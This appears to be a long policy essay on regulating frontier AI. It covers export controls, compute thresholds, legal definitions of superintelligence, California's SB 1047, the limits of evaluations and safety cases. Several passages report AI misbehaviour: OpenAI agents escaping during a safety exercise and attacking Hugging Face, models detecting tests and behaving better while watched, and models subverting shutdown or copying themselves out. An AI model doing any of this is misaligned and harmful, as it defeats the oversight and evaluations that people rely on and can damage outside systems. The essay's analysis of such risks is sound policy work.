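| A "Manhattan Project" for AI | American companies stop racing one another | Power becomes more concentrated, and the government may run the project badly |

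The first row is part of a wider disagreement about secrecy. Several of Muehlhauser's ideas were meant to keep frontier models from spreading, by controlling exports and protecting companies from theft. *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends something close to the opposite. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that AI companies should publish practically everything about how they train their models, and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. He fears a company or a president with exclusive control of the most powerful AI at least as much as he fears the technology's spread.

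People who fear the risk can reasonably support or oppose openness, because its effect depends on what other rules are in place. Published research helps every competitor in an unrestricted race, but under an agreement that limits how fast anyone can develop AI, it lets outsiders check whether a company is taking risks.

### Disagreement about the best plan

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Some people who share his fears see that as a reason to demand a stricter policy. Nate Soares of MIRI praised the scenario but doubts that it would work as written. In comments collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026), he argues that people who work with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers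 and then proceed to superintelligence anyway. He prefers a complete shutdown, which the group calls Plan S. The group is sympathetic but thinks that governments would be hard to persuade and that a shutdown would not last.

These two views depend on different facts. If alignment is so hard that a decade of well-funded research would fail to solve it, Plan A only postpones the catastrophe, and its best feature is that it might convince leaders to stop. If a shutdown would collapse after a few years, it could be worse than a managed slowdown, because chip factories would have kept working in the meantime. Kokotajlo warns that developers could then resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power. Plan A has the same weakness, so he wants the parties to destroy any data centers built after the deal if it breaks down.

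Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher chose another way, comparing four strategies by what would have to go right for each. According to *we need breadth first ai safety plans*, their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is a sensible test, but it can mislead, because one very unlikely condition is worse than several likely ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped write the scenario, suggests looking at what happens when a plan is only partly carried out. He thinks Plan A does well here, since verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. He doesn't expect the full plan to happen but thinks it is worth pushing for something like it.

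### Export controls on AI chips

Ben Buchanan, the Biden adviser, defended export controls on chips as a good idea on almost any view, but the staff of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether they are good. A list of useful steps in Kokotajlo's interview includes "enforcing or repealing export controls." Either could help, because a badly enforced control may be worse than a strict one or none at all. It gives China a reason to smuggle chips and build its own without denying it very many.

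Supporters of export controls argue that if China can buy fewer advanced chips, its developers will have less computing power and fall further behind the United States. They say a country with a one-year lead can spend some of that year on safety without losing first place, which a one-month lead wouldn't allow.

The argument against controls is that the same longer lead makes America more confident of winning, which gives it less reason to negotiate. But China has more reason to want a deal if it expects to lose. An agreement needs both governments, so the result depends on which of them is reluctant. Marsh thinks controls could help if America wants a deal and China is stalling. If both already want one, making the race less dangerous for America could leave fewer terms that each side would prefer to racing.

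A simple calculation shows how easily the sign can change. Let d be the chance of a deal, a the risk of catastrophe with a deal, and b the risk without one. The overall risk is

R = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Suppose d is 10%, within the AI Futures Project's range, and a is 15%, as Kokotajlo estimates. Marsh thinks a deal at least halves the risk, so let b be 30%. The overall risk is then 28.5%. The table shows how export controls would change these figures under some invented assumptions.

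| Effect of the controls | Chance of a deal | Risk without a deal | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | 30% | 28.5% |
| A deal is less likely, but the longer lead pays for useful safety work | 5% | 29% | 28.3% |
| A deal is less likely, and the lead pays for less safety work | 5% | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| China becomes more willing to make a deal | 15% | 29.5% | 27.3% |
| The race intensifies, and the chance of a deal stays the same | 10% | 31% | 29.4% |

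If controls halve the chance of a deal, they reduce the overall risk only if the longer lead cuts the risk of racing by at least about 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely. The threshold also depends on how dangerous a race would be. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If b, the risk of racing, were 60%, the longer lead would have to cut it by about 2.4 points to make up for the same drop in the chance of a deal. So someone who is more afraid of AI may reasonably be more skeptical of a policy meant to win the race.

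Of the facts that would help settle the matter, the most important is probably what American leaders would do with a longer lead. If they would slow down and work on safety, the case for controls is stronger. Under Plan D they wouldn't, so the lead would help very little. The record so far isn't encouraging, since four leading companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause when their models become dangerous.

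The value of export controls on chips also depends on when AGI arrives. They do the most good if it arrives before China can make enough chips of its own. Over a longer period, they may lead China to build the chip industry they were meant to prevent, which would make later controls less effective. Intelligence agencies can track Chinese chip production, but they can't track when AGI will arrive.

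Smuggling may be less of a problem than Marsh fears. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. Kokotajlo also thinks that Chinese progress largely follows from American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, America could regulate its own companies and lose less of its lead than people assume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which also calls for a deal, acknowledges that this would give up the American lead but argues that racing would be worse.

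How much each government wants a deal is the hardest fact to establish, because a government about to bargain has good reason to hide it. Serious talks would reveal more about this than further analysis would.

Changing the policy may be easier than answering all these questions. Marsh is more enthusiastic about letting China buy chips with built-in verification mechanisms. America would then use its control over exports to prepare for a deal. Muehlhauser saw a similar benefit in controls on chipmaking equipment, which help preserve a single supply chain where governments could later add safety measures. In both cases the restriction leaves an agreement possible, which removes one of the main ways it could do harm.

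### Acting too early

People who take the risk seriously may still want Congress to wait, because an early law can lock in a bad approach. Companies organize themselves around the first set of rules, an agency hires people to enforce them, and both then have reasons to keep them. The 1992 law on home taping was designed around digital audio recorders, but people began copying music on computers, which the law generally didn't cover. A licensing law for AI could fail in the same way if legislators designed it around today's huge training runs and dangerous systems were developed without them.

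Delay can also limit later choices. Marsh points out that a deal becomes harder to verify each year, as China makes more of its own chips and the world has more computing power to track down. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Matthijs Maas of Cambridge similarly warned that AI policy, though still flexible, would become more rigid as the public and interest groups made up their minds.

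The possibility of lock-in is therefore a better argument for laws that are easy to change than for having no law. Marsh's committee, for example, would expire after two years. Muehlhauser prefers being able to slow AI down later to slowing it down immediately. This is similarly flexible, because a government with a working off switch for large clusters can decide later when to use it.

### Raising the alarm

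Warnings that persuade politicians AI is dangerous, but don't include a remedy, may lead them to choose one that makes things worse. Most obviously, they may conclude that their own country has to build the technology first. In the January 2026 count of members of Congress who seemed to take AGI seriously, seven of the 21 were worried mainly or only about losing a race to China, so people who had hoped to slow AI development can't count those seven as a success.

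One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects candidates to compete over who has the toughest answer on AI, and thinks the simplest answer will win. On that view, a government takeover of the AI companies would beat any complicated treaty, and would be no more drastic than Prohibition. A takeover might stop the companies from racing one another, but it could also put the most powerful AI under one president, one of the outcomes Marsh and Kokotajlo most want to avoid.

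These are reasons to offer a proposal along with the warning, but a detailed proposal has problems of its own. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of *AI 2040*, objected that it mixes things its authors want with things they included for realism, so readers can't easily tell which parts to aim for. He also recommended removing the dates, since people would fixate on 2040 and ignore the rest. Séb Krier says that anyone can design a scenario that favors a particular outcome, and that so much detail makes this one seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly but defends the exercise of planning. Timothy B. Lee, who had complained in a headline that nobody knew what to do about AGI, found the plan so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start.

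Lee doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, so no version of the plan was likely to satisfy him. For legislators who are already worried, a specific proposal is still more useful than another warning. They can reject it, amend it, or ask what it would cost, and critics can look for ways it might backfire before it becomes law.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

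Stix and Maas suggest that people don't have to settle their disagreements before they act. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who can't agree on principles may still agree on a particular measure, each for their own reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. The approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute won't end soon.

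Despite their division, people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term risks might both support rules on military AI or measures against disinformation. They might also agree that researchers should take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, although the first group is thinking about fraud and the second about advanced AI.

Stix and Maas compare two groups of scientists to show that unity helps a group influence policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, opponents of missile defenses agreed on specific policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public quarrel in 2003 and may have missed a chance to influence policy. These cases are only suggestive, because it is hard to know how much of the missile scientists'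 success came from their agreement and how much came from the American and Soviet governments' own interest in a treaty.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can fall apart when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. They add that it may stop a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. They think the worst result is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing a rule.

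The method works when people want the same policy for different reasons. It is harder to apply when they disagree about whether a policy reduces or increases the risk. Someone who thinks export controls reduce the risk and someone who thinks they increase it want opposite things, and a compromise between them could easily be controls with loopholes, which suit neither.

An alliance between people who disagree about policy is more promising for measures that gather information. Someone who wants to win the AI race might support tracking chips to catch smugglers, while someone who wants a treaty might support it to verify one. A person who has no idea which of them is right could support it too, because several of the facts needed to tell whether export controls raise or lower the risk are about where the chips are. The alliance would come under strain as soon as the tracking worked, because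 its members would then have to decide whether to use the information to tighten the controls or to negotiate.

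## Writing a rule: which systems it covers and what counts as compliance

Legislators who agree on a policy still have to decide which systems the law covers and what counts as compliance. For sulfur dioxide, Congress covered power plants above a certain size in megawatts and required monitors in their smokestacks to measure emissions. For AI, legislators have only a rough way to define which systems are covered, which goes out of date, and hardly any way to define compliance.

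### Compute thresholds

Many bills on frontier AI use a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can work out this number before training. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations.

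In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a year later sets the threshold at 10^25, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, the model Altman discussed with the Senate in 2023, both fall between the two thresholds. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the lower threshold.

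Whether a threshold is too low depends on what a developer must do after crossing it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer would have to let the Department of Energy test the model. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, it would have to stop work until a new department had written safety rules. Covering a harmless model would be a nuisance under Hawley-Blumenthal but very expensive under Sanders-Casar, yet Sanders-Casar has the lower threshold. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but only to presume that a model poses a systemic risk, and the company can try to rebut that presumption.

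The main advantage of a compute threshold is that everyone can tell beforehand who is covered. A company has to reserve the chips and the money for a large training run months ahead, so it can't exceed the threshold by accident. Hawley and Blumenthal rely on this when they extend their bill to anyone who takes steps to begin such a run. The weakness is that computation itself does no harm, and two models trained with the same amount of it can differ a great deal in what they can do. A ton of sulfur dioxide, by contrast, does roughly the same damage whichever plant emits it.

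### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The central estimate means that efficiency improves almost threefold a year. If it improves g-fold a year, the number of years until a tenth of the computation is enough is

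t = log 10 / log g

t is about 2.1 years at threefold a year and about 1.3 years at sixfold, which is slightly faster than the top of Epoch's range. The table shows how much computation a developer would need to match a model that was exactly at the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold when the law passed.

| Years after the law passes | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
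| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is included because the testing program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the slower trend held for all seven years, which is doubtful, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about a seventh of the roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

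Something like this has already happened. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. V3 was the better model, but neither bill would have covered it.

One remedy is to let officials change the threshold. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution, which the president could veto, so the threshold would probably stay at 10^26 for years. The Sanders-Casar bill would have its new secretary adjust the threshold every year. That is a better response to technical change, though a secretary who disliked the law could presumably raise the threshold until the law covered nobody.

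Lowering the threshold also has a limit, because the law would eventually cover too many developers for officials to watch closely. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, the secretary would have to lower it from 10^25 calculations to about 10^24 in two years. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^25 calculations cost about $14 million and 10^24 cost about $1.4 million, which a university can afford. Within a few more years the law would cover small companies and hobbyists.

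Some drafters add a cost threshold to the computation threshold. In Illinois, *SB3444* defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computation. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, required both. At the prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the two definitions would cover much the same models at first. But if prices fall until $100 million buys several times 10^26 operations, a model that took just over 10^26 would still meet the Illinois definition but not the California one. The California definition therefore spares small developers but is more likely to miss a dangerous model.

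### Computation after the first training run

Training used to consist mostly of one very large run in which a model learned to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good answers to problems. They may also train a small model on a larger one's output, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. A finished model can often do better on a hard problem if its operator lets it work longer.

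A careful drafter can deal with the first of these. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is less clear. It covers a system "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but defines computing power to include the resources used to deploy and run models as well as to train them. A company's lawyers would say that only training counts, and they would probably be right, though the government could cite the definition to argue otherwise.

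Counting the computation a model uses after release would be harder, because a developer can't know before training how long customers will run the model or how many copies they will run at once. Axios reports that over a thousand of OpenAI's agents took part in the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. No one could have predicted what that many agents could do together from the amount of computation used to train a single model.

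### Covering companies, data centers or abilities

Another option is to set the threshold by revenue. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

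A law could also apply to a company as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed selecting companies by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development. The law would cover everything the company does, including its security and the models it uses only internally. Such a law would fit the incidents of 2026 better than a rule about releases. Hawley and Blumenthal would forbid an unregistered developer to "deploy" a model, meaning give anyone outside the company access to it. OpenAI's agents were still in a safety exercise when they broke into Hugging Face, so the ban would not have applied to them, although OpenAI would already have had to take part in the testing program.

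An earlier bill, from the 118th U.S. Congress, set its threshold at data centers with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations. If that means operations per second, such a center could in principle perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, or in about a month at realistic efficiency. Officials can find a large building more easily than they can audit a training run. But a developer might split the work among several smaller buildings, and most work in a large data center is unrelated to frontier models.

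In 2024 the Senate's working group preferred to regulate systems by what they can do. In principle that is the right approach, since people fear AI's abilities, and a capability threshold doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. Such a threshold can govern release fairly well, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule about training has to use something officials can observe earlier, namely computation or spending. The obvious compromise is to use a compute threshold to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide what other requirements they face.

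### Legal definitions of superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence must define ability, because ability is what it bans. Sanders and Casar published two versions of their definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Under both versions, a system that doesn't meet this first test is still covered if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity or, in the press release only, to destroy it.

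The earlier wording of the first test might have banned products already on sale, because a frontier model of 2026 arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording is narrower, but a court would still have to decide whether a system must outperform the average adult or the best specialist in each field. There is also no official list of domains, and whether a system exceeds people in most of them depends on how one divides up human abilities. If mathematics counts as one domain and each kind of manual or social skill as another, a system that does all of science better than any scientist could still fall short.

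Researchers have tried to make this sort of definition measurable. A paper described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests to cover ten areas of cognition and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%. Writing such a score into law would settle the argument about lists and comparisons, but the score applies only to a finished model. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average error in predicting text, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear.

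The second test describes what the sponsors fear, and it is even harder to apply. A system's ability to disempower humanity depends on the world's defenses as much as on the system. The same model might be able to overthrow a government if it controlled a million copies of itself, but not from inside a locked laboratory. There is no safe way to run the test. A specialized system for designing pathogens might also qualify, though nobody would call it superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

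So a developer generally couldn't tell before training whether a planned system would meet either test, and a court might not be able to tell afterward, except in extreme cases. This is a particular problem for a criminal law, because the Constitution requires such laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk and didn't know how much was enough. A defendant charged with building a system capable of disempowering humanity would raise the same two objections.

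The defendant wouldn't necessarily win. The Court in *Johnson* objected mostly to judging an imaginary typical crime, and a jury in an AI case would be judging an actual system. The prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill also apply to people who act recklessly, which in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a prosecutor would not have to show that executives knew they were building superintelligence. Internal forecasts that the next model might escape control, followed by a decision to train it anyway, could be enough. The definition could work tolerably well against a company that announces it is building superintelligence, but it gives much less guidance to a company training an ordinary successor to its last product.

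The sponsors partly make up for this by restricting some abilities that come earlier. The bill also covers systems with dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Developers can test for these abilities more easily than for the power to overthrow a government. But the sponsors also warn in their press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) uses statements like this to argue that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. Someone who thinks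 current systems are too dangerous may find that acceptable, but it makes it misleading to describe the bill as a ban on a hypothetical future technology.

The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence is stricter because a system must meet three conditions: it works autonomously for long stretches on broad goals, it matches or exceeds people across most domains, and it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control. "Potentially" and "plausibly" would be hard for a court to interpret, but little depends on them because no company has a duty that begins when its system becomes superintelligent. The definition only determines what the Department of Energy studies.

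Another definition in the same bill could do more damage. The bill's testing program would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any "loss-of-control scenario". That phrase covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that answers in English after its user asks for French would qualify. Every existing model does something like that, so the measured likelihood of an incident would be close to 100% for all of them, and Congress would learn nothing from the results. The drafters could fix this by requiring that the behavior involve serious harm or an attempt to avoid correction.

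President Trump complicated the vocabulary further in September 2026 by ordering federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of AI, which is broad and probably includes a bank's fraud detector. The order doesn't apply where a law provides otherwise, such as by defining the term differently. It also asks for a proposal to write the new term into federal law. If Congress adopted both that proposal and the Sanders-Casar ban, the same phrase would refer to an industry the government promotes and to a crime.

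### What a company has to do

Once drafters have decided which systems to cover, they can require developers to use a particular method, achieve a particular result, or follow a process for managing the risk. A building code that specifies wall thickness prescribes a method, and it works only if engineers know how thick the wall should be. The acid rain program prescribed a result, and officials could let plant operators choose how to achieve it because they could measure the tons emitted. Food law often prescribes a process. American meat plants must identify where contamination could occur, plan how to prevent it, and keep records that inspectors can read.

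Legislators tend to require a process, such as writing and following a safety plan, when they know too little to prescribe anything else. This lets the company, which understands its own product best, work out the details. But officials then have to judge whether the plan is any good, because a company can fully follow a bad one.

The table applies the five questions from the acid rain program to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. Both bills mostly prescribe a process.

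| What the rule must specify | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system | Developers of covered models |
| What triggers the duty | Training above 10^26 calculations | Training above 10^26 calculations that costs over $100 million |
| What they must do | Join a federal testing program and hand over code, data and model parameters on request | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
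| How officials judge compliance | By whether the developer took part | By a yearly outside audit and, in a lawsuit, a court's view of what was reasonable |
| What follows a breach | A fine of at least $1 million a day | Penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat, if the breach causes harm or an imminent threat |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill specifies everything an official would need to enforce it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* accurately describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release. But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests. A developer may release a model after taking part in the program and supplying what the department requested. Even if the model failed every test, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks and could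 start selling the model the next day.

The standards would come later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend certification procedures, licensing requirements and other forms of oversight to Congress, and update the recommendations every year. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Musk set out the same order in 2017, in which government first gains insight and then writes rules. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill because it would create an institution that could keep the government informed about fast-changing technology, and finds only a handful of small problems. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also expects more regulation to follow, but is less enthusiastic. It argues that a duty to provide information, backed by fines, is already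 regulation in practice and would be certain to grow, and it notes that the bill provides no new money. Senator Marsha Blackburn included a program of the same name in a much broader bill, according to a summary from her office.

Altman's 2023 proposal included a license and a test but no standard. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines more precisely which systems it covers but, unlike the proposal, gives the government no power to refuse approval.

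### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 did contain a power to say no. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and by the time it passed, it forbade a developer to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harm meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
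- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The third item is a clever way to put loss of control into law because it doesn't depend on what a machine intended or on a definition of AGI. The Illinois bill borrows much the same language. SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible for harm from a model repeating information in a textbook.

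Wiener's bill originally demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm. Critics thought this sounded like a guarantee, and in August 2024 he changed it to "reasonable care", the standard from ordinary negligence law. In the best-known account of that standard, given by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is almost the break-even test, and a jury would have as much trouble as Congress estimating the probabilities.

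Courts rarely do the arithmetic. They usually begin with what careful companies in the same business do, and SB 1047 would have required developers to consider industry best practices and government guidance. Industry practice is a low standard for AI, because the leading companies' safety frameworks contain so little. But negligence law allows a court to find an entire industry careless. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tugs had none. Radios already existed, though, and their benefit to the tugs was obvious. A court could use the same reasoning against a developer that had skipped an outside audit, but not against one that had failed to align a superintelligence.

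Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the top Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the science of AI safety was immature and that the bill relied on guidance that didn't yet exist. Other opponents thought it unfair to hold developers responsible for what strangers do with their models, and compared it to suing a company that makes electric motors. Companies and academics who publish their models worried that nobody would dare to release one. Wiener had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a developer that publishes a model can't restore safeguards that users have removed, so the worry remained. Supporters replied that negligence law already applied to AI companies and that the bill mainly required them to write down and follow the promises they had made in public.

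Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its coverage. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted adaptable rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

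The first objection has held up fairly well, and DeepSeek's model provided evidence for it three months later. But it is an odd reason to have no rule, because covering the largest models doesn't prevent anyone from regulating small ones too, and from 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold. The objection about settings makes sense for biased hiring software but is much less convincing for loss of control, since a model can copy itself to outside computers while its owner is using it to summarize email.

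SB 1047 shows that a legislature can draft a rule against catastrophic AI risk. California's legislature amended the bill after companies objected and passed it by large margins, and Newsom did not say that reasonable care was too vague to enforce. But the legislature could not supply a technical standard that developers could use to judge in advance whether a model was safe enough to release.

### Why tests have no pass mark

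A legal pass mark, like those for driving tests and crash tests, is an obvious way to supply the standard but would be hard to defend. AI evaluations have several weaknesses that make them unsuitable for this, although they have become much more sophisticated since 2023.

Some tests have become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached at least 16 hours. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the result gives only a lower limit on its ability. If Congress had banned the release of models that could do 40 hours of skilled work on their own, METR could not have determined whether Mythos was legal.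 Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and pay experts to spend days working through them, and the models may have improved again by the time the tasks are ready.

Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Car regulators had this problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Volkswagen's engineers had built the software for this purpose, so investigators could find it and the company could be punished. In an AI system, the same behavior can develop during training without anyone at the company intending it.

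A third limit is statistical. If a model does nothing dangerous in n independent trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of dangerous behavior is below about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out a rate above about 0.3%. Even at a rate of one in a million, a product that millions of people use every day could behave dangerously every day. To rule out a rate higher than that, testers need about three million clean trials, and the trials have to resemble real use, including whatever rare situation would provoke the behavior.

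Tests are still useful. If a model succeeds at designing a weapon in a test, it can design one, and a law could sensibly forbid its release until the developer adds safeguards. But a test that finds no danger proves little. A law that set a pass mark would count that result as evidence of safety, and a company that had passed would have a good defense in court if the model later did harm.

### How much risk is acceptable

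Even with a perfect test, regulators would need a number to compare its result with, as they have in other dangerous industries. American regulators accept a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one severe core damage accident per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. It derived this from its broader 1986 goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's existing risk of accidental death.

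There is no agreed limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The companies' frameworks mostly describe abilities that would worry them, without giving the probability of disaster they would accept. For a future with rapid progress, the median estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel works out to about a 0.13% chance per year of an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. That is 13 times the probability that the nuclear benchmark allows for core damage at a single reactor, and core damage may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. The risk those experts describe would be far too high under any standard that Congress has accepted for another industry.

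Choosing a number is a political decision that requires no new science. Congress could declare tomorrow that no AI system may have more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Showing that a system complies is harder. Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years, so engineers instead measure how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down, and calculate the total risk. They can do this because they designed the parts, know how they work, and have decades of accident reports to correct their mistakes. AI developers have little comparable knowledge or accident history, so lawmakers can't simply copy the nuclear and aviation figures into an AI law.

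### Safety cases

The usual proposed solution is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain why its precautions are sufficient, and persuade the regulator. Legislators don't need to know the right precautions, and the standard can rise without a new law as engineers learn more.

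*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make that a system is safe. The simplest is that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe even if it tries. If it is capable, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one. The fourth argument is that another, trustworthy AI system has judged it safe. Developers have been able to rely on the first argument for most of the models released so far, but it gets weaker as capabilities improve, and it depends on tests that models are now outgrowing. The last two arguments require progress on alignment that nobody has made yet.

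A written safety case would at least show where the argument is weak. When OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026, AP reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders can't check that confidence, though the policy may be sensible. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to name the safeguards, say which failures each one is meant to prevent, and give evidence that it works.

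If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. For the whole case to be wrong less than once in 10,000 times, each claim would have to be about 99.999% certain. A developer can add backup safeguards, as aircraft designers do, so that no single mistake is fatal. But the backups help only if they don't share a hidden flaw, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues raised about safety tests.

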